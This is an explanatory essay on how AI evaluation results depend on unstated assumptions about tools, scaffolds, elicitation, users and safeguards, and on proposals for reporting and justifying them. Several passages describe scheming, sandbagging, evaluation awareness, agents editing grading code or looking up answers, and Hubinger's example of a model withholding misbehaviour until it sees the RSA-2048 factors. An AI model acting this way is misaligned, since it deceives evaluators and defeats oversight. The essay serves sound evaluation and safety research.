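# Unstated assumptions about the environment in AI alignment and capability evaluations

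## What an evaluation result assumes about its surroundings

In an AI evaluation, testers give a model a task, record its output and score it. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run evaluations before they release a model and publish the results in a model report, also called a system card or model card. Most readers of a model report want to know how the model will act once other people have it, which the testers could not observe. Predicting this from a test result requires environmental assumptions, which are assumptions about the model's surroundings: what tools it had, what software ran around it, how hard the testers tried, who used it and which safeguards were on. If one of these assumptions is false, even an accurate score can mislead people.

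The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the well-known problem that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world.

### What the tests measure and what developers conclude

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) splits tests for severe harm into two groups. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. Alignment evaluations measure its propensities, meaning what it tends to do with its abilities, such as whether it resists shutdown or helps a user who plainly means harm. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) compared systems with similar abilities and found that differences in their tendencies, such as aversion to risk or readiness to answer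 beyond their knowledge, led to predictable differences in how well they performed.

An evaluation claim is a statement, based on test results, about what a model can or will do in use. An inability claim is that the model cannot do some dangerous thing, and a propensity claim is that it will not tend to do a harmful thing even if it could. *Safety Cases* (2024) explains the difference with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant and cannot steal anything (inability), or because the robber is not inclined to steal (propensity). It may also be safe because the robber is in jail, but only as long as the jail holds.

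An infant cannot steal the diamond whether or not someone locks the door. Similarly, a full inability claim must hold in every realistic setting, even if the developer removes all restrictions and publishes the model for anyone to download. But the evidence for it comes from a few settings that testers built.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, put the two claims into one formula. Their subject is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend:

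P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes the outcome, if it schemes)

A developer can show that the whole is close to zero by showing that any one factor is. Balesni and colleagues observed that developers were mostly relying on inability, and considered the science of alignment too young to make the "will" factor a core argument. Their sketches are for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

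Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 makes claims about both capability and propensity. On capability, Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model does not cross its CB-2 threshold. A model would cross that threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. As part of the evidence, experts worked out attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights on the level of a world-leading expert. The median rating among the biologists was 2, and nobody gave a 4. On propensity, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. It drew on simulated audits and on monitoring of its own staff's use, where the model worked around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored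 outputs.

Some results do not support an inability claim, meaning a claim that the model lacks a capability. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached its Critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, went further and said that Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". That condition is an explicit assumption about the environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had predicted that early safety cases would rely mainly on inability arguments, and that these would stop working as models grew stronger. This has now happened to at least one developer in cybersecurity.

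Early model reports were much shorter. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record of its intended uses and users, its developers' assumptions, and its performance across different groups of people, instruments and environments. The proposal already tied results to the conditions they applied to, although its examples were a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the template predates general-purpose AI and has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations. Testing for dangerous capabilities became a basis for company policy in 2023. In May of that year, Shevlane and colleagues argued that sufficiently worrying results should delay or pause a training run and could count against a release. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) names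 two plans from 2023 in which evaluations play a large part, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Policies like these, which set out how a developer tests for severe risks and what it does about them, are called frontier safety frameworks. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025.

### From the test setting to deployment

Nearly every evaluation claim has the same form:

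Model M scored s on task T in setting E. Therefore M will (or will not) do X in setting D.

An evaluation result carries over to deployment, where people use the model, only if no difference between the two settings affects what was tested. There are always differences, but most are harmless, such as the city where the servers are located. Which differences matter depends on what is being tested. Access to a command line matters little when testing whether a model knows the history of virology, but a great deal when testing whether it can hack into a bank.

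The test task often differs from the real one too. Testers can't safely ask a model to build a bioweapon, so they use a safe proxy task instead. To conclude that the model lacks the dangerous ability, they must also assume that failing the proxy means it would fail the real task.

Measurement researchers call the link between E and D external validity. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that statistics alone cannot establish it. A tester can write down a probability distribution over everything users might type, but future users may not follow it, because what they type depends on their own choices, the model's earlier replies, the interface and the work they are doing. Someone has to argue that the test represents a particular population of users and explain why that population is the right one.

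Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a score has to reflect the model's ability (internal validity) before anyone can ask whether that ability carries over to real use. They admit that the boundary between these two questions depends on what the testers claim. Suppose a limit on text length cuts a hacking test short. If the testers claim to have measured the model's general ability to hack, the limit makes the measurement invalid. If they claim only to have measured this model under this limit, the measurement is valid, but applying it to real use still assumes that real attackers would face the same limit.

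More testing in the same setting does not help either, and there is a short proof of this. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, treat behaviour as a function of the model, the software around it and the context. For some property P, such as the rate of deception, they define

ED = P(test) − P(deployment)

where ED, the evaluation differential, is the gap between the average score in test-like contexts and in ordinary use. Now take two models and score each on an even mixture of both contexts. One scores 1 whenever the context looks like a test and 0 otherwise. The other scores ½ everywhere. Both average ½, yet the differential is 1 for one model and 0 for the other. An average over any number of runs cannot tell them apart. Only a comparison of the two contexts can.

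### Five kinds of assumption

The simplest of these assumptions is about tool access. A chatbot without web search can only guess tomorrow's weather, but the same model can give the forecast if it has a search tool. Anyone who claims that a model "cannot" do something is therefore assuming that nobody will give the deployed model a tool it lacked in testing.

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and repeated turns. For example, ten years of family emails pasted into one message will exceed the model's context window, but a scaffold that feeds in one month at a time and keeps notes will let the same model summarize them.

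Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. For example, someone who gets a bland letter by typing "improve this letter" can get a good one by supplying samples of their own writing, asking for five drafts and picking the best. In tests for dangerous abilities, elicitation can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. In Balesni and colleagues' strict version of the assumption, testers must either bring out something close to the model's ceiling or know how to estimate the ceiling from what they saw. This includes assuming that the model is not sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

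The user population matters because people differ in what they get out of a model. If a chatbot invents a tax deduction, an accountant will notice, but a first-time filer may copy it onto the form. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that findings from participants who know AI well may not carry over to people with less experience. Anthropic's weapons experts saw the same pattern with Mythos 5.1, where users who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught its errors more often, while those who did not carried the errors forward.

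Finally, a result can depend on monitoring and safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters, account checks and surveillance of use that limit what a deployed model does. Suppose a supermarket's chatbot accepts a fifteen-year-old's order for wine, but the age check at the till blocks it. The finding that teenagers cannot buy wine there holds only while the check works. Testers want safeguards off when measuring what a model can do, because a refusal scores the same as a failure, and on when measuring what the public product will do. Anthropic released the same model in two versions, Fable 5.1 with stricter safeguards and Mythos 5.1 with looser ones, and notes which one each test used. For some biology tests it used scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because refusals were lowering the results.

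How much of this is enough depends on the threat model, which describes who or what might cause harm, how, and with what resources. Ten minutes of prompting may be a fair approximation of what a bored teenager would try, but it is a poor approximation of what an intelligence agency would.

### Why the errors run in different directions

A poor test setting usually makes a model look less capable than it is, because a single problem can cause a failure, such as a missing tool, contradictory instructions, a time limit, or a refusal that the grader counts as a wrong answer. Kirgis and colleagues collected many such cases, including a scoring bug in HCAST, a suite of tasks for AI agents, that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Safety Cases* similarly notes that a developer can easily show that a model has a dangerous ability by having it do the task, but that it is hard to show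 that a model lacks one.

Some errors instead push a score above the model's real ability. Kirgis and colleagues also found agents that looked up the answers online, copied a fix from the project's later history, or edited the code that graded them. Still, a claim that a model lacks an ability relies on a low score, so the usual error, a score below the model's real ability, is the dangerous one for that claim.

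An alignment evaluation can overstate or understate how aligned a model is. It can overstate alignment if the model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. When the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, it acted covertly more often, and when they introduced reasoning about being in an evaluation, it acted covertly less often. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the developer has promised a rate of no more than 10% in use. If the test setting suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%, which breaks the promise even though the test appeared to confirm it.

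A test can also make a model look worse than it does in the product. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on its claude.ai website, where the model's standing instructions include safety guidance, than it did without those instructions. Testers also may not need to remove all of a model's suspicion that it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that a high-stakes task may make a model suspect a test, but that if the same tasks come up in deployment, the suspicion will too. So a tester who knows that a setting was poor can guess which way a capability score is off, but not which way an alignment score is off.

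### Three ways an assumption fails

Some assumptions fail because nobody wrote them down, so readers could not dispute them. Barnett and Thiergart found one in the standard evaluation procedure. If evaluators cannot get a model to do well on the proxy tasks, everyone proceeds as if it is unlikely to have the dangerous ability and is therefore safe to deploy.

Other assumptions are stated but false. For example, testers might report that the test machines had no internet connection when a technician had left one open. In one respect, this is worse for the reader than an unstated assumption, because the written statement gives them false confidence.

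An assumption can also be true during the test and become false later. For example, the developer might add a web browser to the product, users might discover a new way around the refusals, or someone might publish a better scaffold. Shevlane and colleagues gave this as a reason to continue testing after release. *Safety Cases* proposes a "deployment window", a fixed period for which the safety argument holds and after which the developer must make it again.

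A better reporting template can reveal unwritten assumptions, but catching a false one requires checking the actual setting, and catching one that has stopped being true requires repeating that check. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish a list of their assumptions and justify each. An assumption register would be a maintained version of that list, with evidence, an owner, a check and an expiry date for each entry.

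### The blanks in one sentence

Suppose a model report contains the sentence "The model failed all ten intrusion tasks." To conclude that the model will not help anyone break into a network, a reader would need the following.

- Which version of the model did the testers use, and had the developer trained it to refuse such requests?
- What tools did it have, and what scaffold?
- How many attempts did it get at each task, and how long could each one run?
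- What did the testers do to improve its performance, and did they look for sandbagging?
- What counted as a failure? Did a refusal, or nine steps out of ten?
- How do the ten tasks compare with a real intrusion, and could a skilled person do them?
- Which attacker does the claim concern, with how much skill and money?
- Which safeguards were on during the test, and which will be on in the product?
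- What result would have led the developer to the opposite conclusion, and did it decide this in advance?
- Which later change would make the result out of date?

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask for many of the same things in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Their list includes the model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation, the number of runs and the results that would rule a capability in or out. They note that a reader often cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model, weak elicitation or safeguards that nobody had seriously tried to break. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds a question about which populations and deployment settings a test represents poorly. Audits have found many of these items missing from published model reports.

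With some of the gaps filled, the invented sentence might become: "A March version of the model, with its refusals trained away, made twenty attempts at each of ten intrusion tasks on lightly defended machines. It had a command line, no internet access and two hours per attempt. It completed none of the tasks, while a professional tester completed eight." This is decent evidence of what a lone amateur could do with the model and the same tools in an afternoon, but much weaker evidence of what a criminal group could do if it built its own scaffold, connected the model to the internet and let it run for a month.

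## The case for stating and justifying every assumption

A low score can come from a weak model or a poor test, and readers have to look at the assumptions to tell which. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that regulators should require developers to list those assumptions and justify each one as part of their case for safety. On this view, a safety claim is unsupported until its assumptions are public and defended, even if the claim is true. The developer should have to justify them because it knows how it ran the tests, and because other people would suffer much of the harm if it were wrong.

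OpenAI's 2025 model o3, for example, matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI concluded that the model was close to being able to help novices make known biological threats, but not there yet. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) complained in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that the company did not explain how those scores led to that conclusion, or which scores would have changed it. OpenAI may have been right, but outsiders could not check its reasoning.

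### Three assumptions about an existing model

Barnett and Thiergart find three assumptions behind the claim that an existing model lacks a dangerous ability:

1. The threat modelling is complete, meaning that the evaluators have thought of every route by which the model could cause serious harm.
2. The proxy tasks are valid, so a model that could do the dangerous task could also do the safe one.
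3. The elicitation is adequate, so a model that could do the proxy task did do it in the test.

Together they form a chain:

serious harm ⇒ a dangerous ability on the list ⇒ ability at the proxy task ⇒ success in the test

The testers see no success and reason backwards to conclude that there is no harm. This argument depends on all three assumptions and fails if any one of them is false. Running the same test more often can help only with the last assumption.

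*Safety Cases* gives inability arguments almost the same structure but also requires that the model remain unable to do the proxy tasks after release, as it learns or as people modify it.

### When failing a proxy shows inability

Failure at a proxy task shows inability only if success at the proxy is necessary for the dangerous task. Someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel, but someone who fails a written exam on tides still might. Success at the proxy doesn't have to be sufficient for the dangerous task. Plenty of people who can swim a length would drown in the Channel, so passing the proxy removes one reason for thinking the model safe but doesn't prove it dangerous.

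Developers sometimes claim that a model must succeed at a proxy task to have a dangerous capability. In a passage that Stein-Perlman quotes, Anthropic wrote that consistent success at a set of hacking puzzles is "likely a minimum requirement" for giving meaningful help in cyber operations, because real systems run more complex software, change quickly and resist repeated attempts. This is plausible for break-ins that exploit a software flaw, but an attacker can also phone a help desk and talk someone into resetting a password. A model that fails all of the puzzles might still write an excellent script for that call, so the developer would need a separate proxy for this kind of attack.

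Evidence that success at a proxy task is necessary for the real capability is hard to get. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked through an inability argument for hacking and suggested using expert judgement and experiments in which people of known skill attempt the same tasks. They describe a proxy as a task on which performance correlates with the real capability, but correlation isn't enough for their argument, which treats failure at the proxy as showing that there is no concern. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a statistical check. Before researchers apply a proxy to a less similar task, it should predict results on similar tasks that were not used to fit the prediction, for example with an R² above 0.25. R² is the share of the variation in results that the prediction accounts for, so a proxy could pass while leaving almost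 three quarters unexplained. The check would help to reject bad proxies, but it wouldn't show that success at the good ones is necessary.

Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. The company then used proxy tasks to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of the two. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Stephen Barrett and colleagues (2026) looked for severe harms that had needed no stealth and found two. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to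 the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike's is above it, and one counterexample is enough. DeepMind could reply that both were accidents, while a schemer would have to plan the damage without being caught. However, its argument relied on ordinary oversight stopping people from causing severe harm, and at CrowdStrike it didn't. A model with access to the same kind of channel might need only one harmful change that looks like a mistake.

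The reviewers also found that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment.

### Why misuse is easier than autonomous action

How much elicitation is adequate depends on who might draw out the dangerous ability. If the worry is misuse, testers have to get more out of the model than an attacker could. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) call this "a clear bar" in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. With advantages such as access to versions of the model without safety training and the freedom to fine-tune it on dangerous tasks, testers can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not a nation-state with its own specialists and secret data. They also lose these advantages if someone steals or publishes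 the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so a claim about misuse can depend on how well the company guards its computers.

Goemans and colleagues set a similar standard. If the threat is a sophisticated attacker, testers should keep improving the prompts, tools, scaffold and fine-tuning until further work brings little gain.

If the worry is that the model will act on its own, there is no outside attacker to outdo. The two requirements are:

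- Misuse: the best result testers get ≥ the best result attackers could get
- Autonomy: the best result testers get ≥ the best result the model could get by itself

Testers can estimate attackers' abilities by studying attackers, but they run the evaluation to find out what the model could do by itself. A misaligned model may use its abilities better than any tester can, or it may sandbag. Fine-tuning can counter sandbagging when testers have examples of good performance to train on, but nobody has examples of an ability that no human has, such as finding a still-unknown type of security flaw.

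Goemans and colleagues were more hopeful about fine-tuning. They argued that a scheming model could resist it only with a large, sudden jump in capabilities, which testers might notice by tracking trends across related models. They also considered sandbagging less relevant to a case that covers only misuse.

Developers still make claims about what their models cannot do autonomously. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 does not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research and is not close to substituting for its researchers and engineers. Comparing a model with staff avoids some problems with artificial proxy tasks, but it still assumes that the model is not holding back.

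Even for misuse, Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that the three assumptions were defensible only in principle. They thought it extremely likely that evaluations at the time missed important threats or failed to bring out what the models could do. On their account, the most defensible claim is limited to amateurs misusing an existing model whose weights are secure.

### Seven assumptions about future models

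Developers don't test continuously. They test at intervals and go on training in between, so they also need a reason to think that the next model will be safe until the next test. The usual reason is that some simpler "precursor" ability will appear first and serve as a warning. *Declare and Justify* lists seven assumptions behind this, which in plain words are:

1. Evaluators can foresee the threats that future models will pose.
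2. A model has to gain the precursor ability before it can gain the dangerous one.
3. The tasks used to detect the precursor are valid proxies for it.
4. Testers elicit the precursor adequately.
5. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability, measured in computing power, is wide enough for at least one test to fall inside it.
6. Developers keep track of everything that makes models more capable, including better algorithms and scaffolds.
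7. Developers can use this information to forecast capabilities accurately.

Barnett and Thiergart call the assumptions behind this approach "unjustifiable" in their follow-up. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability could be narrower than expected, so that the dangerous ability arrives between two tests. There could also be no gap, for example if one advance produced both at once. And a better algorithm can make a model more capable without extra computing power, so a testing schedule tied to computing power would miss the change.

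This matters less for misuse, because a surprised developer can still test the finished model and decide not to release it. For a misaligned model, that test may come too late, since the harm could start during training or internal use.

METR, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from autonomous AI, made a forecast of this kind when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated that the model succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 2 hours 42 minutes. Extending the past trend aggressively, it got a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, below the level it thought necessary for the dangers it was considering. METR stated that this forecast held only without a major breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power. It also conceded that AI systems might contribute to a takeover without its two precursors, for instance by sabotaging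 work at an AI company. Because METR stated these assumptions (7 and 2), readers can dispute them.

### Does the rule amount to a halt?

Under Barnett and Thiergart's full rule, developers publish their assumptions with a justification for each, outside experts review them, and regulators halt development if the evaluations show unacceptable danger or the justifications are inadequate. A developer whose model failed every dangerous task would therefore still have to stop if it could not explain why those failures are evidence of safety. Evaluations would be worth running even without adequate justifications, because they can still reveal a danger.

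Reviewers would need some standard for an adequate justification. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes a checklist with an example of a justification that should clearly fail, in which an evaluation is offered as proof that AI systems lack an ability even though its designers assumed this from the start. Review also takes time, and the six reviewers of DeepMind's safety case needed about four person-months for one round, with little help from the company.

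An obvious objection is that the rule would stop frontier AI development now, if many of the assumptions cannot yet be justified. Barnett and Thiergart accept that many cannot. They admit in the follow-up that they have no adequate alternative, because nobody understands AI systems well enough to guarantee their safety. They recommend that developers commit to stopping when a dangerous-capability test is triggered, at least until the developers can make a more principled case for safety. They also warn that companies will be tempted to use the immaturity of the science as a reason to carry on.

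They wrote both papers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team wants a halt anyway. MIRI favours building the means to restrict dangerous AI development internationally, and then using them. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), describes a global moratorium that would last until there is justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk, which might take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Barnett wrote with Scher, Abecassis and others, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but keep today's safe uses. An international halt would answer a second objection, that if one careful company stops, less careful ones will take the lead. Without such a treaty, a national version of the rule would still face that objection.

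Other researchers would keep the list and drop the automatic halt. Goemans and colleagues think an imperfect safety case is useful because it makes the reasoning more rigorous and shows people where they disagree. Their own template would have trouble meeting a strict demand to justify everything, because it leaves some claims as assumptions without evidence, including the claim that they have identified every important cause of weak elicitation. It is hard to see how anyone could prove such a list complete, so a workable rule has to specify how much doubt is acceptable.

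In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that developers identify the simplifications in a safety case and argue that each is "true enough" for the decision at hand. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, which deals with AI judgements about people in areas such as hiring and healthcare, proposes milder consequences than a halt. If the justification for a claim fails, the institution must narrow the permitted use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider the decisions it affected.

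Anthropic did something similar in May 2025. In a statement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude 4 You* (2025), the company wrote that it could no longer clearly rule out a dangerous level of weapons-related capability for Claude Opus 4, as it had for every earlier model. It released the model anyway, with the stricter protections that this level would require. A developer that does this has to show that the protections are adequate. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) starts from a model that is dangerous without safeguards and argues that they reduce the risk to that of a less capable model. Relying on safeguards is a reasonable alternative to a halt when the threat is misuse, but it is weaker against a misaligned model, which may itself try to get around them.

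A list of assumptions without consequences can also leave readers unable to check whether a developer's answers are correct, as METR's experience with OpenAI shows. METR introduced an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5 and wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that OpenAI's answers made it more confident that the results were not misleading. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a table of its key assumptions beside OpenAI's assurances, such as the statement that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR added that it had assumed these statements were true and had not independently verified them. The only support the table gives for one assumption is that OpenAI shared confidential information. Readers can still see what METR assumed, which is more than most model reports offer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received updated answers to a similar questionnaire.

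### What the list leaves out

Elicitation is the only one of the five environmental assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart list by name. They treat scaffolds and specialised tools as elicitation methods that a tester should try. This covers a tester who forgot to give the model a browser, but not a developer who adds one to the product a month later. Users appear only as attackers, under threat modelling. The list doesn't cover differences between ordinary users, such as an accountant and a first-time tax filer who get different results from the same chatbot.

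The list also omits monitoring and safeguards, which is understandable because a full inability claim has to hold without them. But most people use models with safeguards on, and a propensity claim about a released product depends on those safeguards. Evaluation awareness is missing as well, although the follow-up raises the problem.

Because of these gaps, the reviewers of DeepMind's case could not tell whether "the model" meant Gemini alone or Gemini with a scaffold, long-term memory and tools. The reviewers also could not tell whether the "internal deployment" it covered meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees.

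## Other answers: standard reporting, realistic tests, safety margins and audits

DeepMind could have answered its reviewers' questions about tools and users in a few sentences, without justifying anything. Some researchers would start with that kind of disclosure. Others would make the tests more realistic, add safety margins or bring in auditors. Some doubt that evaluations can settle whether a model is safe.

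### Report the conditions and let readers judge

STREAM is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin and colleagues revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and they cite the reporting guidelines for clinical trials as a precedent. Developers can use it as a template for a model report, and others can use it to grade the finished report. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets, or half a point if it meets only the minimum.

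The criteria cover which threat a test is relevant to, how the testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's performance, how the model and people scored on it, and what the developer concluded. All of this has to be in the model report. If the report leaves out human scores, the developer gets no credit for them, even if the paper that introduced the benchmark includes them.

Three criteria deal with elicitation:

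- The report must state which versions of the model the testers used, and whether any was identical to the released one. If they tested only other versions, full credit requires an estimate of how far those differ in ability from the released model.
- It must state which safeguards were active during each test and whether the testers tried to get around them. Full credit requires saying how hard they tried, or why they didn't try.
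- It must describe the prompts, the tools, the scaffold, any fine-tuning, and how the testers chose among several answers. Full credit requires more detail, including the limits on time and text.

McCaslin and colleagues wrote an example answer for the safeguards criterion about an invented company. Its red team (staff who play the attackers) spent 240 hours over six weeks developing 47 ways around the model's refusals, along with other attacks on its safeguards. A reader who expects real attackers to spend 2,000 hours can discount the result.

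Another criterion requires the report to state which results would have changed the developer's conclusion and, for full credit, whether the developer registered this in advance with the public or a credible third party. In the sample answer, the company told two government institutes beforehand that it would raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions were met, one of which was the model beating the average human expert on two or more benchmarks. To meet this criterion for o3, OpenAI would have had to give the deciding scores that Stein-Perlman found missing.

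Under STREAM, a report can get full marks for carefully describing a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues accept this because the standard is for grading reporting, and readers are left to judge safety themselves. A developer that never tried to get around its own safeguards can still earn full credit by explaining why, and the standard doesn't require the developer to halt if the explanation is weak.

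Leaving the judgement to readers works only if the report is true and some readers have the time and expertise to judge it. Testers who wrongly believe that the test machines are offline will repeat that mistake in the template. *EvalCards*, which proposes a much shorter format for general use, warns of "compliance washing", where a developer satisfies a disclosure rule with something incomplete or flattering. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking for specifics, such as the question writers' experience in the field, rather than a general account of how the test was developed.

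The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Its authors think it would be fairly easy to extend to hacking and other dangerous abilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared it with three model reports that developers published before the standard existed. STREAM does not cover propensity, so a developer could follow it perfectly without reporting what the model tends to do.

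### Test the configuration that people will use

Even a perfect description of a test leaves readers to work out how each difference between the test and the product affects the results. Testers can spare them some of this work, such as guessing what a missing tool would have changed, by giving the model the same tools, standing instructions and filters as the product.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why testing the model alone can mislead. One is "configuration drift", where the model stays the same but the system around it changes. A developer might add a tool, relax a filter or send some users' requests to a different model, and any of these could make misuse easier. Another reason is that safe parts don't always make a safe system. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm inside a scaffold that chains many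 small steps. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when the model has worrying abilities.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies part of this idea to systems that don't exist yet. Google tries to test its models with suitable scaffolding, computing power and other aids, so that it can assess the systems people will probably build with them.

There are often too many configurations to test. Suppose a developer sells a model with three sets of tools, four sets of standing instructions, two filter settings, and memory that users can turn on or off. That gives 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48 configurations, before counting any instructions that business customers write themselves. Brundage and colleagues add that developers also keep internal research versions, previews for partners, and versions fine-tuned for particular customers. One of these may be much riskier than the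 flagship product, even if the flagship is well controlled. A developer therefore has to choose a few configurations to test and argue that the rest are no worse, which is itself an assumption about the environment.

Testing the deployed configuration is also the wrong way to support a full inability claim, which has to hold without safeguards. It suits propensity claims better, since a model's tendencies can depend on its instructions and tools.

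But a realistic test of propensity may still fail if the model can tell that it is a test. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) that a cautious model could assume it is always in a test until it sees compelling evidence otherwise. In an example Hubinger takes from the researcher Paul Christiano, the model waits to see the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, but nobody has found them. A model that misbehaved only after seeing the factors would pass every test, because the testers couldn't provide them.

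This is an extreme case, since such a model would also behave well in deployment until someone found the factors. But other evidence is also easier to check than to fake. A model working for a real company might see years of emails between hundreds of people, with old jokes and half-finished arguments, and a tester would struggle to fake them consistently.

### Give the model more help than an attacker could

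Testers can also make the test more favourable to the model than deployment will ever be. If a bridge holds 30 tonnes in a test, engineers can open it to 10-tonne lorries without listing every lorry that might cross. Testers can remove the model's safeguards, add tools, fine-tune it and have skilled people work on it. If the model still falls well short of the dangerous level, it should fall short for a weaker attacker too.

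Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes this as a substitution, in which the developer replaces the attackers it can't observe with a red team that is at least as dangerous. In one example, the red team has 100 full-time contractors. They probably outnumber the lone-wolf terrorists who might use the model, and each is probably more skilled. The developer has to compare only the labour and skill on each side, without predicting what a terrorist would type.

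A simple formula shows what the margin is for. Let T be the score at which the ability becomes dangerous, b the best score the testers get, and g the most that attackers could add to it. The inability claim holds if

b + g < T

or, put another way, if the margin T − b is larger than g. If the red team really is better than every attacker, g is zero or less, and any score below T will do. The margin is there in case the red team isn't better, and to allow for attackers improving before the next test.

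Suppose a score of 60% would be dangerous and testers measure 40%, leaving a margin of 20 points. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate good reporting with invented results in which a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions but reaches 63.7% with a better scaffold, higher limits on time and text, and the best of five answers. If attackers could make the same 16.4-point gain, a 20-point margin would be enough, but a 10-point margin would not.

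Some developers and regulators already use margins. Google sets "alert thresholds", which should warn it that a model may reach a critical level before the company's next full assessment. It may test more often or move these thresholds if progress is so fast that its "safety buffer" becomes too small. Google says it is conservative because other people may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it puts into assessing them. It makes an exception for automating AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder at that than it does. For that risk, it may also look at how much its models are speeding up its own work. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers quantify a safety margin that accounts for gaps in their evaluations, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

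Removing safeguards doesn't always raise a model's score. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 did better with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because the training that removed its refusals also made it less capable. A careful tester would run both versions and use the higher score.

Barnett and Thiergart object to using safety margins at all. They argue that a test shows a model can do at least a certain amount, but not how much more it could do, so nobody knows how large the margin should be.

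Redwood Research concedes that no company can hire a red team that matches the whole machine-learning research community, and that an existing model can become more dangerous as that community publishes better methods. It proposes testing against current attackers and repeating the test as methods improve, since the red team can use the same newly published methods as lone-wolf terrorists. This is a reasonable answer for a model that stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can respond if the next test goes badly. It doesn't work for a model whose weights are public, because the developer can't take them back. It also doesn't help with autonomous action by the model, where there is no outside attacker to match.

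### Why a margin doesn't work for propensity

A safety margin depends on being able to rank settings by how much they help. If testers give the model internet access and attackers don't, the tested model can ignore the internet and do whatever the attackers' model does. So if setting B offers everything that setting A offers, and the testers find the best way to use it,

best score in B ≥ best score in A

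Testers can therefore learn about many weaker settings from one strong one.

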